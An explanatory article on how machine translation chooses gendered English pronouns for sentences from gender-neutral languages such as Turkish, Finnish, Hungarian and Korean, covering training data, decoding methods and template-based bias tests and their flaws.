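# How machine translation chooses "he" or "she" when the source language does not say

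## What the source sentence leaves open

Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian, Persian and Basque have third-person pronouns that do not distinguish "he" from "she". A program translating from one of these languages into English usually has to choose one, even when the original does not indicate the person's gender. Google Translate, for instance, used to write "he" when a Turkish sentence was about a doctor and "she" when the same sentence was about a nurse, as the Google engineer Melvin Johnson acknowledged in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (2018).

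The doctor sentence is "o bir doktor" in Turkish, "hän on lääkäri" in Finnish and "ő egy orvos" in Hungarian. Word by word, the three look like this:

| Language | Pronoun | Verb | Article | Noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | o (he, she, it) | none | bir (a, one) | doktor (doctor) |
| Finnish | hän (he, she) | on (is) | none | lääkäri (doctor) |
| Hungarian | ő (he, she) | none | egy (a, one) | orvos (doctor) |

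No word in the table would change if the doctor were a man instead of a woman. The Turkish and Hungarian sentences have no verb, and the Finnish verb "on" has the same form for everybody. Unlike French "un" and "une", the articles do not change with gender. English "is", "a" and "doctor" are also neutral, so only the pronoun shows gender in the English translation.

Sometimes the source has no pronoun at all. The Turkish question "Biliyor mu?" is a verb followed by a question particle, and it can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?". Johnson uses this example to explain why a program cannot search for a list of pronouns to find the sentences that leave gender open. He estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries to Google Translate allow both a feminine and a masculine translation.

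Possessives can also leave gender open. The Turkish sentence "Onun yardımı paha biçilmezdi" means "Her help has been invaluable" or "His help has been invaluable". It comes from GATE X-E, a collection of test sentences described in *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2023). Another example from the collection, "Torunun işini seviyor olmalı", means "Your grandchild must love her job" or "his job". It has no separate word for "her" or "his", and only an ending on "iş", the word for "job", marks possession.

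### Words that do carry gender

Speakers of these languages can still state a person's gender, and some ordinary nouns include it. In *Finnish perspective*, the linguist Laura Hekanaho (2023) calls Finnish "genderless" but not "gender neutral", because it has no gendered pronouns but does have gendered vocabulary. Turkish has "anne" for mother and "baba" for father, and separate words for an elder sister and an elder brother. But "yeğen" means either niece or nephew, and "kardeş" means a sibling of either gender unless the speaker adds "kız" (girl) or "erkek" (male).

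Job titles work in a similar way. Hungarian speakers can add "-nő" (woman) to "orvos" (doctor) to get "orvosnő" (woman doctor), but "orvos" alone can still refer to a man or a woman. Turkish speakers usually add a separate word, as in "kadın doktor" (woman doctor). The similar "kadın doktoru", with one more letter, means a gynaecologist, who may be a man.

"Bilim adamı", the Turkish for a scientist or scholar, is literally "science man" and is harder to classify. Rarrick and colleagues count it as marking the person as male, so they treat "he" as the correct pronoun in the English version. Friederike Braun, in *Türk Dil Yapısında Cinsiyet* (2021), the Turkish translation of an article from 2000, notes that "adam" has a secondary sense of "human being", although it means "man" when used in the singular for a particular person. Finnish has many similar compounds. For example, "virkamies" (civil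 servant) ends in the word for "man", but Finns also use it for women. A translator has to judge whether the speaker used such a word to mean a man.

Because some nouns carry gender and the pronouns do not, a sentence can specify one person's gender and leave another's open. Rarrick and colleagues illustrate this with the Turkish sentence "Babası vasiyetinde evi ona bıraktı", which is word for word "his or her father / in his will / the house / to him or her / left". Both "Her father left her the house in his will" and "His father left him the house in his will" are correct. The will is "his" in both because a father is a man. The grammar does not require the heir to be the father's child, so "Her father left him the house" is also possible, though less natural.

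A second pair of sentences from the same paper involves two people. "Kardeşine ziyarete gelip gelmeyeceğini sordu" could become "He asked his sister if she would visit", but the Turkish doesn't specify the gender of the person who asks or of the sibling. Rarrick and colleagues count nine valid English versions, including those with "sibling" and with singular they ("they" used for one person). If the sentence begins with "Kız kardeşine" instead, the sibling is a sister and three versions remain. Both Turkish sentences can be translated as "He asked his sister if she would visit", so a reader who has only the English cannot tell which gendered words come from the source and which the translator added.

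### Underspecification

This gap is called underspecification. The source sentence gives no information on a point that the target language normally expresses, here a person's gender. Underspecification is easy to confuse with ambiguity, where a word has several meanings and the speaker intends one of them. The Turkish word "yüz", for example, can mean "face" or "hundred", and in "yüz lira" the second word makes clear that it means "hundred". The pronoun "o" has a single sense that fits a man or a woman. Someone who knows a doctor only from a signature on a prescription can say "o bir doktor" ("he or she is a doctor"), and the sentence is complete. Engineers often use "ambiguous" for both cases, as Johnson does for the Turkish queries.

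A better reading of the words resolves an ambiguity but not underspecification, because the missing fact has to come from outside the sentence. Often that fact is available. In "Annem hastanede çalışıyor. O bir doktor", the first sentence means "My mother works in a hospital", so the second can only mean "She is a doctor", and "he" would be a mistake. The word "o" is still neutral, but the reader now knows whom it refers to. If the second sentence appears alone, nothing supports either "he" or "she", and neither is a mistake.

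Names fall between these cases. Beyza is typically a woman's name, and most Turkish readers would expect "her" in a sentence about Beyza's dinner. But Rarrick and colleagues treat names as not marking gender, and list "her", "his" and "their" as valid. This rule is defensible for a test collection, though an editor would probably question a human translator who wrote "his dinner" without further evidence.

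### What a language obliges its speakers to state

The classic account of the problem is the linguist Roman Jakobson's 1959 paper *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation*, which argued that languages differ "in what they must convey and not in what they may convey". Any language can express that a doctor is a woman, but languages differ in whether their grammar lets a speaker leave the doctor's gender out. Jakobson took the idea from the anthropologist Franz Boas, who had observed that a language's grammar determines which aspects of an experience its speakers have to express.

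Translation is easier when the source language has a grammatical category that the target language lacks, because the translator can use an ordinary word instead. Old Russian, for example, had a special form for exactly two brothers, which can be translated into English as "two brothers". Translation is harder when the target language has a category that the source lacks. Translators from Turkish into English face this problem because Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she".

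In Jakobson's example, the English sentence "I hired a worker" leaves out information that Russian requires. To translate it accurately, a Russian needs to know whether the worker was a man or a woman, because the sentence must use either a masculine or a feminine noun. An English speaker might find a question about the worker's gender irrelevant or indiscreet. The Russian also needs to know whether the hiring was completed, because the verb has a different form for each case. The Russian sentence, however, leaves out whether it was "a" worker or "the" worker.

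Jakobson concluded that repeatedly translating an isolated sentence back and forth could strip it of its original content. For example, a correct Turkish translation of "She is a doctor" is "o bir doktor", which does not indicate gender. Anyone translating it back into English has to supply a gender, which may not be the original one. Jakobson added that the richer the context of a message, the smaller the loss.

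A human translator therefore looks for context first. In a novel or a medical file, the doctor's gender usually turns up within a page or so. If it does not, the translator can ask the author or the client, or word the English so that it also leaves the gender open. Jakobson describes this last option for translating "She has brothers" into a language with separate forms for two and for more than two. The translator either picks one form or writes "either two or more than two brothers", which is faithful but clumsy. English has less awkward ways to avoid specifying gender. The translator can use singular "they", repeat the noun ("the doctor"), or rebuild the sentence so that it needs no pronoun.

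When none of this works, or when the translator does not notice the gap, the translator has to write one gendered form even though the source favors neither. Human translators do not choose the two forms equally often. *Markering af gender på tyrkisk*, a study in a Danish student journal, found a "male-as-norm" principle in English translations of a Turkish text.

### Neutral words and the people who read them

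That finding fits with a larger body of research on Turkish. A word can be grammatically neutral and still bring a man or a woman to mind, an effect Braun calls covert gender. Her six years of research included experiments with more than 1,000 native speakers. The covert gender of "polis" (police officer) was male and that of "sekreter" (secretary) female, as one would expect from who does these jobs. In one experiment, Braun tested the general word "kişi" (person) in a context that gave no hint of gender. Of 386 participants, 64% understood a man, 14% understood a woman, and the rest took the word to include both. Knowledge of the population cannot explain this male lean, since about half of all people are women. *Examining Covert Gender Bias* (Ciora, Iren and Alikhani, 2021) cites a later chapter by Braun, from 2001, for the same lean in "insan" (human being).

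Braun also asked 404 participants to translate into Turkish a short English text about someone hurt in a traffic accident. She varied the person's occupation and gender, and the English pronouns showed the gender each time. Turkish does not require translators to mention gender, and 72% of the translations left it out. In the other 28%, participants added a gendered expression. They marked gender in 50% of the translations about women but only 5% of those about men. They mostly left even a male secretary's gender unmarked. Braun concedes that the English pronouns may have encouraged marking in general, but the pronouns cannot explain the difference between women and men, because the English texts marked both alike.

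An unmarked Turkish sentence may therefore give some evidence of gender. If half the accident texts concerned women, Braun's percentages imply that roughly two in three of the unmarked translations were about a man, because the participants had explicitly identified so many of the women as women. This evidence is statistical, comes from a translation exercise, and concerns the habits of Turkish writers. The proportion would be different for another kind of text, and someone who writes "o bir doktor" has still not stated the doctor's gender.

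Mila Engelberg studies covert male bias empirically in *Finnish. The communication of gender in Finnish*. Braun, who compares Engelberg's results with her own, reports that Finnish words for people also tend to be understood as male, and that Finns also specify gender more readily for women than for men, as in "naisarkkitehti" (woman architect). The male bias seems weaker than in Turkish. These findings concern nouns and do not measure how Finns understand the pronoun "hän".

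### What the program has to go on

A modern machine translation system is a program that has learned from examples in a parallel corpus, a collection of texts in two languages in which each sentence is paired with its translation. OPUS, a public source from which Rarrick and colleagues drew their sentences, offers many such corpora, including ones made from European Parliament proceedings, TED talks and film subtitles. In training, the program gradually adjusts a very large set of numbers until the English sentence that a person wrote becomes a likely output for the foreign sentence paired with it, and nobody gives it a rule for translating "o".

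The English half of a parallel corpus contains many gendered pronouns, and most of the people who chose them had good reasons. A subtitler who wrote "She's a doctor" had seen in the film that the character was a woman. But the training example typically includes only the Turkish line and its English translation, not the film. Across many such pairs, the Turkish pronoun "o" is translated as "he" in some and "she" in others, and often only the other words in the Turkish sentence, such as "doktor", could account for the difference.

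## How a system arrives at one pronoun

A neural translator, the type of program behind today's online translation services, writes its English version of "o bir doktor" one word at a time. It first splits the Turkish sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. It then recalculates each list using the other tokens, so that the numbers for "o" depend on the "doktor" two words later. It uses all these numbers to calculate how likely each token in its English vocabulary is to be the first word of the translation. "He" and "She" get most of the probability, and a little goes to words such as "It", "They" and "The". After the first word, the program repeats the calculation for the next one, with the words already written as extra input.

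English puts the subject first, so the pronoun appears before "doctor" does. The occupation can still influence the pronoun, because the program processes the whole source sentence before it writes anything.

### What training contributes

The probabilities come from the translated pairs. According to Kuczmarski's *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (2018), the service learned from hundreds of millions of translated examples on the web. Suppose "o bir doktor" occurs in 100 pairs, and the human translation is "He is a doctor" in 70 of them and "She is a doctor" in 30. Some of the translators knew the doctor's gender and others guessed, but the pairs don't show who guessed.

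For each pair, training imposes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the human translator's word. If the program gives "He" the probability p and "She" the remaining 1 − p, the average penalty over the 100 pairs is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is about 0.61. It is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.76 at p = 0.9, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1, because a program that had ruled out "She" would be badly wrong 30 times. Training therefore pulls the program toward the proportions in its data rather than pushing the probability of "He" up to 1.

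In real training, a given sentence may occur twice or never, so the program has to carry over patterns from other sentences with "doktor", or from sentences about surgeons and dentists. But the translators' habits can still show up directly in the output. The journalist Kayser-Bril reports in *Automated translation is hopelessly sexist* that eTranslation, the European Commission's translation service, has a version for intellectual-property case law that translates the Finnish "hän hoitaa lapsia" as "he/she takes care of children". Other services usually made the carer a woman. Markus Foti, who heads the eTranslation team, told him that the engineers had not planned the double form. The legal translators whose work went into the training data had written "he/she", and the program reproduced it.

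Kayser-Bril also searched the French–English part of ParaCrawl, a large public collection of translated web text. The French words for "man" and "woman" appeared in about 1 million and 900,000 phrases, respectively. But female members of parliament and female ministers appeared one-fifth as often as their male colleagues, even though women then held two in five seats in the French parliament and half of the ministries. Some of that gap may reflect older web pages, written when fewer women held office, but a program trained on the collection still learns the proportions in the text.

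Developers can skew the data further when they clean it. Many discard poor sentence pairs using quality estimation programs, which score a translation without comparing it to a human one. Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, gave 11 such programs English sentences that left a person's gender open, each with a feminine and a masculine translation by professionals. The two translations differed only in their gendered words, yet most of the programs scored the masculine version higher. With one widely used program and Italian translations, a typical cut-off kept 75% of the masculine versions and 63% of the feminine ones. At those rates, an evenly divided collection would become about 54% masculine. Zaranis and colleagues tested only translation out of English, so the size of the effect on Turkish or Finnish pairs is unknown.

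### From a probability to one pronoun

A 54% or even 70% lean toward "he" becomes "he" every time because of decoding, the step in which the program turns its probabilities into one output sentence. The simplest method is to take the most likely word at each position. Most translation systems use a refinement of this called beam search, which keeps several partial translations and outputs the one with the highest overall probability. "Is a doctor" is about equally likely after "He" and after "She", so beam search outputs the sentence with the more likely pronoun. The alternative is sampling, in which the program draws each word at random according to its probability.

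Suppose that "he" has a probability of 0.7 and that 70 of 100 doctors in the sentences to be translated are in fact men. The two methods then give these results:

| Method | "He" in 100 sentences | Correct | Women called "he" | Men called "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest word | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Sampling | about 70 | about 58 | about 21 | about 21 |

If 70% of the people referred to are men and the system gives "he" a probability of 0.7, sampling the pronoun reproduces the proportions in the data but is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 for men plus 0.3 × 0.3 for women). Always choosing the more likely pronoun, "he", is right 70% of the time, but all of its mistakes are about women.

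Always writing "he" is more accurate than any mixture of "he" and "she". If a program writes "he" in a share q of the sentences, its expected accuracy is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when q is 1. The same is true of any majority. If 51% of the doctors were men, the most accurate rule would still write "he" every time, and it would be right 51% of the time. Researchers call it amplification when the output is more lopsided than the data. Amplification requires only a rule that treats every error alike and has no information about the individual doctor, so it can occur without hostility to women anywhere in the system.

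Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, measured the effect in translation from German into English. Their system reproduced 35% of the instances of "she" and 33% of those of "her" in the human translations when it used sampling, but 4% and 2% when it used beam search. Beam search also turned feminine pronouns into masculine ones more often than sampling did, and never turned masculine pronouns into feminine ones.

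These figures probably overstate the effect of decoding. Roberts and colleagues wanted to compare outputs of equal quality, measured by BLEU, which scores how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Beam search scores much higher than sampling, so they used beam search with a model trained for only a third of one pass through the data, and sampling with a fully trained model. The shorter training may explain some of the missing "she"s. German also has separate words for "he" and "she", so many of the cases were translation errors, not choices the source left open.

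The results for fully trained models avoid the problem of unequal training. They show that beam search favors the more common word, whatever its gender. It shifted English output toward masculine pronouns, which were more frequent in the training data. It shifted German output toward "sie", which is more frequent than "er" (he) because it can mean "she", "they" or "you".

Developers have a good reason to accept this, since sampling makes translations worse by drawing unlikely words everywhere, not just for pronouns. In the same experiments, a fully trained model gained 14 BLEU points when Roberts and colleagues switched from sampling to search. Chat models often use a compromise, a setting called temperature that makes likely words even more likely before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, a 70% chance of "he" becomes about 84%, and at zero the program always takes the most likely word.

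Some newer systems generate many candidate translations and use a quality-estimation program to pick the best. When Zaranis and colleagues tried this with 50 candidates per sentence, the effect on gender was small and depended on the program. Their measure of the gap between feminine and masculine forms, where zero means balance, went from −45.7 to −46.8 with one program and to −43.5 with another.

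### Masculine default and stereotyped choice

In the doctor example, "he" can have two different sources. The masculine default favors "he" whenever gender is open, whatever the occupation. The stereotyped choice favors the gender that people associate with the occupation. Both lead to "he" for a doctor, so the example does not distinguish them. For a nurse, the masculine default favors "he" and the stereotype favors "she".

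To see how the overall tendency towards "he" combines with the effect of a particular word, consider an example with invented numbers. Suppose the training data makes "he" three times as likely as "she" when the sentence reveals nothing about the person. Suppose also that the word "doctor" doubles those odds, "teacher" halves them and "nurse" divides them by six.

| Occupation | Odds of "he" to "she" | Probability of "he" | Likeliest pronoun |
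|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 6 to 1 | 86% | he |
| Teacher | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | he |
| Nurse | 1 to 2 | 33% | she |

A system like this uses "she" only for words strongly associated with women. The teacher becomes "he" because the word's association with women is too weak to override the default of "he". Someone who tested the system on doctors and nurses would think it followed stereotypes, while someone who tested it on a long list of ordinary jobs would think it just favored "he".

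Research on word embeddings gave early evidence for the occupational part. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, which a program learns from the words that tend to occur near it. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi et al., 2016) takes its title from how an embedding trained on news text completed the analogy. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) showed that the association of English job titles with female words tracked the share of women in those jobs. Both papers studied fixed embeddings of English words, whereas a present-day translator recalculates its numbers for every sentence. The papers therefore show that ordinary text contains these associations, but not how strongly a particular translator uses them.

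The associations extend beyond jobs. Kuczmarski acknowledged that Google Translate had also skewed masculine for "strong" and feminine for "beautiful".

More recent tests find a strong masculine lean but do not always reveal its source. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei, 2025) tested translation between English and languages such as Persian, Indonesian and Finnish. In contexts of leadership and professional success, Google Translate and the language model GPT-4 favored masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones. Because leadership is stereotypically male, either a masculine default or a stereotype could explain this. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested how systems including GPT-5 and Google Translate translate Basque sentences about many different occupations into Spanish and French. It found a systematic preference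 for masculine forms, which points more clearly to a default. However, Spanish and French writers also use masculine nouns for people of unknown gender, so "el médico" (the doctor) is weaker evidence that a system guessed the person's gender than "he" is in English.

### Small changes in the sentence

Decoding outputs only the most probable translation, so a tiny shift in probability can change the pronoun. In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, a study of Hungarian job titles in Google Translate, Farkas and Németh (2020) noticed that the pronoun for a doctor could depend on whether the sentence began with a capital letter and whether it included the article "egy" (a). "Ő egy orvos" and "ő orvos" mean the same thing, and neither the capital letter nor the article indicates gender.

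To the program, though, "ő" and "Ő" can be different tokens with different numbers. They also occur in different kinds of text, since careful writers capitalize the first word of a sentence and people typing a quick message may not. If the probability of "he" is 0.52 for one version and 0.48 for the other, the output changes from "he" to "she". A larger shift, from 0.95 to 0.85, would not change the output. A single translation therefore shows only whether the probability of "he" was above or below 0.5, and a careful tester has to keep the wording fixed or try several wordings.

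### One person, two pronouns

The same mechanism can change a person's gender halfway through a text. *A Dataset for Studying Gender Bias in Translation* (Stella, 2021) explains that traditional neural systems translate each sentence separately. It gives the example of a Spanish biography that begins by naming Marie Curie. Spanish often leaves out the subject of a verb, so the next sentence has no word for "she", and the English version continued with "He received the Nobel Prize in 1903 and in 1911." The system used "he" because it had no record of the first sentence and a Nobel Prize winner was more likely to be a man.

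This error can occur at any "o" in a Turkish text. Given the skews that Kuczmarski described, a system could translate "O güçlü. O güzel." as "He is strong. She is beautiful." even if both sentences were about one person, because it would choose the likeliest pronoun for each sentence separately.

Sampling would make the pronouns less consistent. If each of five sentences had a 70% chance of "he" and the program drew the pronouns independently, all five would match only about 17% of the time. Programs that process several sentences together make fewer consistency errors.

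### Through English into a third language

Guesses made when translating from English can also affect translations between other languages. Developers have few translated texts for many language pairs, so a system may translate into English first and then into the target language. A Google spokesperson called this "bridging" when asked about an experiment in Kayser-Bril's *Female historians and male nurses do not exist*. Kayser-Bril had translated the feminine and masculine forms of 11 occupations between German, Italian, Polish, Spanish and French. Of 440 translations, 182 were wrong, and most of the errors changed a feminine form to a masculine one. For example, the German "die Präsidentin" (the female president) became the Italian "il presidente", which is masculine. Some errors went the other way, as when the German word for a male nurse became the French "l'infirmière", a female nurse.

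In these cases the source stated the gender and English lost it. "The president" and "the nurse" can refer to a man or a woman, so the second step had to guess. When the source is gender-neutral, the first step can add a gender instead. Turkish "o bir doktor" becomes "he is a doctor", and the second step translates "he" with no sign that the first step supplied it. A German translation then uses "er" (he), while a Finnish one uses the gender-neutral "hän", which removes the guess. Going through English can also add a gender that the target language doesn't require. Spanish "es pediatra" means "he or she is a paediatrician", but a translation that passes through "he" may come out as "él es pediatra", which specifies a man.

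Cabrera and Niehues (2023), in *Gender Lost In Translation*, tested how much the bridge language matters. They translated between French and Italian, using sentences whose gender was clear in the source. When their main model translated through English, words about women were wrongly masculine more often than correctly feminine. For words about men, 54.5% were correct and 10.6% had the wrong gender.

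The loss was greatest when speakers talked about themselves, as in "I felt alienated", where French and Italian mark the speaker's gender and English does not. In such sentences, the model got 19.2% of the feminine words right when it translated through English and 29.4% when it translated through Spanish, which keeps the gender. The masculine figures were still much higher, at 48.7% through English and 45.7% through Spanish, so using Spanish removed only part of the gap.

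### When the context is there

A system may not use the relevant words even when it has access to them. In *MiTTenS*, Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues (2024) give the example of a Bengali text translated as "Sarah is my aunt. I really like his jokes." In December 2023 they tested seven systems, most of them general language models that could process a whole passage at once, on short texts with a clearly stated gender. Overall accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 99.1%, but every system did worse when the correct pronoun was "she".

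*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at this failure in decoder-only models, the design behind chat models. Such a model is a single network that continues a text. Given an instruction to translate followed by the source sentence, it writes the translation as the continuation. Older translation systems usually have an encoder that processes the source and a separate decoder that writes the output.

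Manna and colleagues compared how three models translate English into Italian. Llama2 is a general-purpose language model, and TowerBase is the same model after further training on text that included translated pairs. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which is training on instructions paired with good responses.

One of their test sentences was "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books." The Italian for "the librarian" should be "la bibliotecaria" here, and "il bibliotecario" when "she" is replaced with "he". A model got credit only if it translated both versions correctly, so a model that always chose the masculine would get half of the sentences right but receive no credit. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the pronoun with "they", so that nothing indicated gender, and counted how often the model chose a masculine noun.

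| Model | Both versions correct | Masculine when gender is open |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 36.7% | 75.2% |

The models' correct pairs also help to separate the masculine default from stereotype. For Llama2, 73.4% of them involved occupations associated with women. In those jobs, the stereotype makes the feminine form likely and the default keeps the masculine possible, so the pronoun can determine which form appears. For a mechanic, both favor the masculine, and the feminine "la meccanica" never appeared. TowerInstruct's correct pairs were split almost evenly between occupations associated with women and those associated with men.

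Instruction tuning improved accuracy for women but reduced it for men. TowerInstruct got the gender right for 52.0% of the women and 72.9% of the men, compared with 23.3% and 80.8% for Llama2. The newer decoder-only design did not solve the problem by itself, since mBART, an older encoder–decoder model, had scored 38.5% on the pairs in the group's earlier work. All three decoder-only models are small by current standards, and Llama2 dates from 2023, so the percentages may not apply to the largest chat models of 2026.

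Manna and colleagues also examined attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier word when it calculates the next one. In one of the most responsive parts of the network, the average weight on "she" during the translation of the occupation was 0.11 in Llama2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Most of the increase came before instruction tuning, when the translations had not improved. The pronoun seems to have influenced TowerBase's internal calculations more than Llama2's without changing the noun in the translation. The researchers concede that attention weights are only correlational evidence, and they could not identify which part of instruction tuning made the difference.

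## Template tests that count pronouns

People outside a translation company usually cannot see the probabilities its system assigns to "he" and "she", but they can count the pronouns in the output. In a template test, the tester takes a short sentence that leaves gender open, such as the Finnish "hän on ..." ("he or she is ..."), and fills in hundreds of occupations, one at a time. The system translates each version into English, and the tester counts how often it uses "he", "she" or something neutral. Only the occupation changes, so if the doctor and the nurse get different pronouns, the occupation must be the reason. The count does not measure how strongly the system favors one pronoun for an occupation, because each translation shows only which pronoun was more likely.

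### 1,019 occupations in 12 languages

In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018), Prates, Avelar and Lamb ran such a test on Google Translate. They used 1,019 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' table, after removing titles that were too general or had separate forms for men and women, such as "waiter/waitress". Besides Turkish, Finnish and Hungarian, they tested Estonian, Basque, Armenian, Bengali, Malay, Japanese, Chinese, Swahili and Yoruba.

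On average, 58.9% of the translations had a male pronoun, 11.8% a female one and 15.9% a neutral one. In the remaining 13.4%, the researchers' program could not find a pronoun. When Google Translate chose a gender, it chose "he" about five times out of six.

Stereotypes affected how far "he" outnumbered "she". In science, technology, engineering and mathematics, 71.6% of the pronouns were male and 4.2% female, compared with 49.6% and 23.3% in healthcare. But averaged over the 12 languages, "he" was more common than "she" in all 22 of the bureau's occupational categories, even healthcare support.

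The languages differed even more than the fields. The last column here is what remains after subtracting the three published shares from 100%:

| Language | Male | Female | Neutral | No pronoun found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 56.6% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Hungarian | 58.3% | 34.3% | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Turkish | 62.8% | 2.7% | 18.7% | 15.7% |
| Malay | 88.4% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 7.8% |
| Basque | 5.5% | 0.4% | 58.6% | 35.5% |
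| All 12 | 58.9% | 11.8% | 15.9% | 13.4% |

Finnish and Hungarian supplied nearly half of all the female pronouns. For healthcare jobs, "she" was significantly more common than "he" in these two languages, while "he" was more common in Turkish. Google Translate therefore appeared to have a plain masculine default when tested in Turkish, but in Finnish it also showed a strong stereotype.

Prates and colleagues suggest that differences between languages may reflect differences between cultures. Their figures cannot separate the effect of culture from that of the training data, because Google had different translated texts for each language. Translations from a language with many film subtitles in its training data might use different pronouns from translations from one with many official documents.

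### Problems with the words in the frame

Prates and colleagues introduce their method with the Hungarian sentence "ő egy ápolónő", which Google Translate turned into "she's a nurse". But "ápolónő" ends in "-nő", the word for "woman", so "she" is correct. The neutral title is "ápoló". Removing gendered titles from the English list does not help if a title becomes gendered when translated into Hungarian.

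This may have inflated the Hungarian result for healthcare. It explains the Finnish result less easily, because "sairaanhoitaja", the usual Finnish word for a nurse, is neutral. Some other Finnish titles, such as "palomies" (firefighter), which ends in the word for "man", could push the count the opposite way.

The job titles may also have been machine-translated. Ciora and colleagues say that earlier studies, including the one by Prates and colleagues, used an intermediary translator to create their Turkish test data. If a program translates "nurse" as a word for a female nurse, the test sentence already specifies a woman, and the test counts a correct "she" as a stereotype.

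Other titles are odd, such as "paper goods machine setter" and "pile-driver operator" on the American list, which a Turkish or Finnish speaker might never put after "he or she is a". A translation system's training data probably contains few such phrases, so its pronoun may reflect its general default more than anything it has learned about the job. Every title on the list also counts equally. The list has 264 production jobs and only seven legal ones, so the 58.9% is a share of job titles, not of workers or of the sentences people type.

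In Turkish, Finnish and Hungarian, "he" would still have led even if every translation without a pronoun had contained "she". The Turkish lead would have been 62.8% to 18.4%. The Basque figures are much harder to interpret because the Basque frame, "[occupation] bat da", contains no pronoun, which may explain why so few translations had "he" or "she". A neutral pronoun in the translation is not necessarily a success. Turkish "o" can also mean "it", but "it is a doctor" avoids choosing a gender by referring to a person as a thing.

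Prates and colleagues also tested 21 adjectives and concluded that "shy" and "desirable" were translated with more female pronouns. Their percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that they tested each adjective with one sentence in each of 11 languages. If so, the translations for "shy" used "she" in four languages and "he" in three, a difference of one sentence. The translations for "desirable" used "she" in one language and "he" in four, which contradicts the conclusion about that word.

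The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. It dates its experiments to April 2018 in one place and August 2018 in another, and gives both 6.0% and 1.9% as the share of female pronouns for Chinese. Both dates fall before Google began showing two translations in December 2018. But Google can change its system at any time, so nobody can repeat the test on the version that Prates and colleagues used.

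### A single score for Korean

Prates and colleagues left out Korean. *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2019) built a test for Korean and chose its words more carefully. Korean has pronouns for "he" and "she", but speakers can avoid both by using "kyay", an informal word for someone of their own age or younger, or the more formal "ku salam" ("the person").

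The researchers collected 735 occupations from a government employment website and 324 positive or negative descriptions, such as "kind". They left out words that already implied a gender, such as the word for a woman diver. They put each item into four templates, using the informal or the formal pronoun, with or without a polite ending, which made 4,236 sentences.

They then summed up the translations of each group of sentences in one number:

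P = √(p_w × p_m + p_n)

Here p_w is the share of translations with a female word such as "she", p_m the share with a male word, and p_n the share with a neutral expression such as "the person". If every translation is neutral, P is 1. If every translation has the same gender, P is 0. If half are female and half male, P is √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.5, the highest score possible without neutral translations. A system's overall score is the average over seven overlapping groups of sentences.

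Google Translate scored 0.30, Papago (from the Korean company Naver) 0.25 and Kakao's translator 0.12. In the sentences about occupations, the three used a female pronoun 6.9%, 5.0% and 1.5% of the time, and almost never used anything neutral.

Cho and colleagues point out that a higher score does not always mean less bias. A system that writes "he" for everyone scores zero. If it starts writing "she" for hairdressers and nurses, its score goes up, although it has only added a stereotype to its masculine default. Google followed this pattern for occupations, writing "she" for hairdressers and fashion designers and "he" for engineers and professors. Papago scored lower for occupations, but it often wrote "she" for researchers and engineers and "he" for jobs in cooking. Cho and colleagues suspected that Naver had deliberately adjusted it.

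*Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) lists ten Hungarian sentences with the English that Google Translate produced. The person who is beautiful, sews, cooks, raises a child or bakes cakes is "she", and the person who is clever, reads, teaches, does research or earns a lot of money is "he". Because each pronoun appears five times, these translations would score 0.5 on the Korean index, and any test that reports only totals would miss the pattern. The ten sentences are illustrations, not a sample of Google's output.

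The square root also makes the index very sensitive near zero. Google's score of 0.057 for the formal sentences came entirely from about seven neutral translations among 2,118.

An even split is also the wrong goal for some sentences. Google translated a Korean sentence about someone having a period as "He's on a period." Choosing the pronoun at random would still have produced "he" half the time. Cho and colleagues therefore recommend neutral or evenly divided pronouns only where the sentence gives no clue to gender, and they chose their test words to avoid such clues.

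### When the frame changes the answer

The sentence frame had the largest effect in the Korean test. Google Translate wrote a female pronoun in 20.3% of the sentences with the informal "kyay". It never did so with the formal "ku salam", although the occupations and descriptions were the same. "Ku salam" literally means "the person", which would have been neutral and natural in English, but Google almost always translated it as "he".

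Cho and colleagues think that formal Korean is more common in news articles and technical reports, and that these texts are more often about men. The word "person" may also have contributed, since Braun found that Turkish speakers tended to understand even a general word for a person as male.

Ciora and colleagues found something similar in Turkish. They put 97 adjectives that Turkish undergraduates had used to describe men and women into "O ..." ("he or she is ...") and then into "O ... birisidir" ("he or she is someone who is ..."). The second version adds a word for "someone" but no information about gender. Of the sentences translated with "she" in the first version, 74% changed to "he" in the second. Only 2.8% of the "he" sentences changed to "she".

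Most of the female pronouns in this experiment came from the translation company SYSTRAN's program, which wrote "she" for 24.5% of the adjectives, compared with 2% to 3% for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The change from "she" to "he" therefore reflects SYSTRAN's output more than that of the other three.

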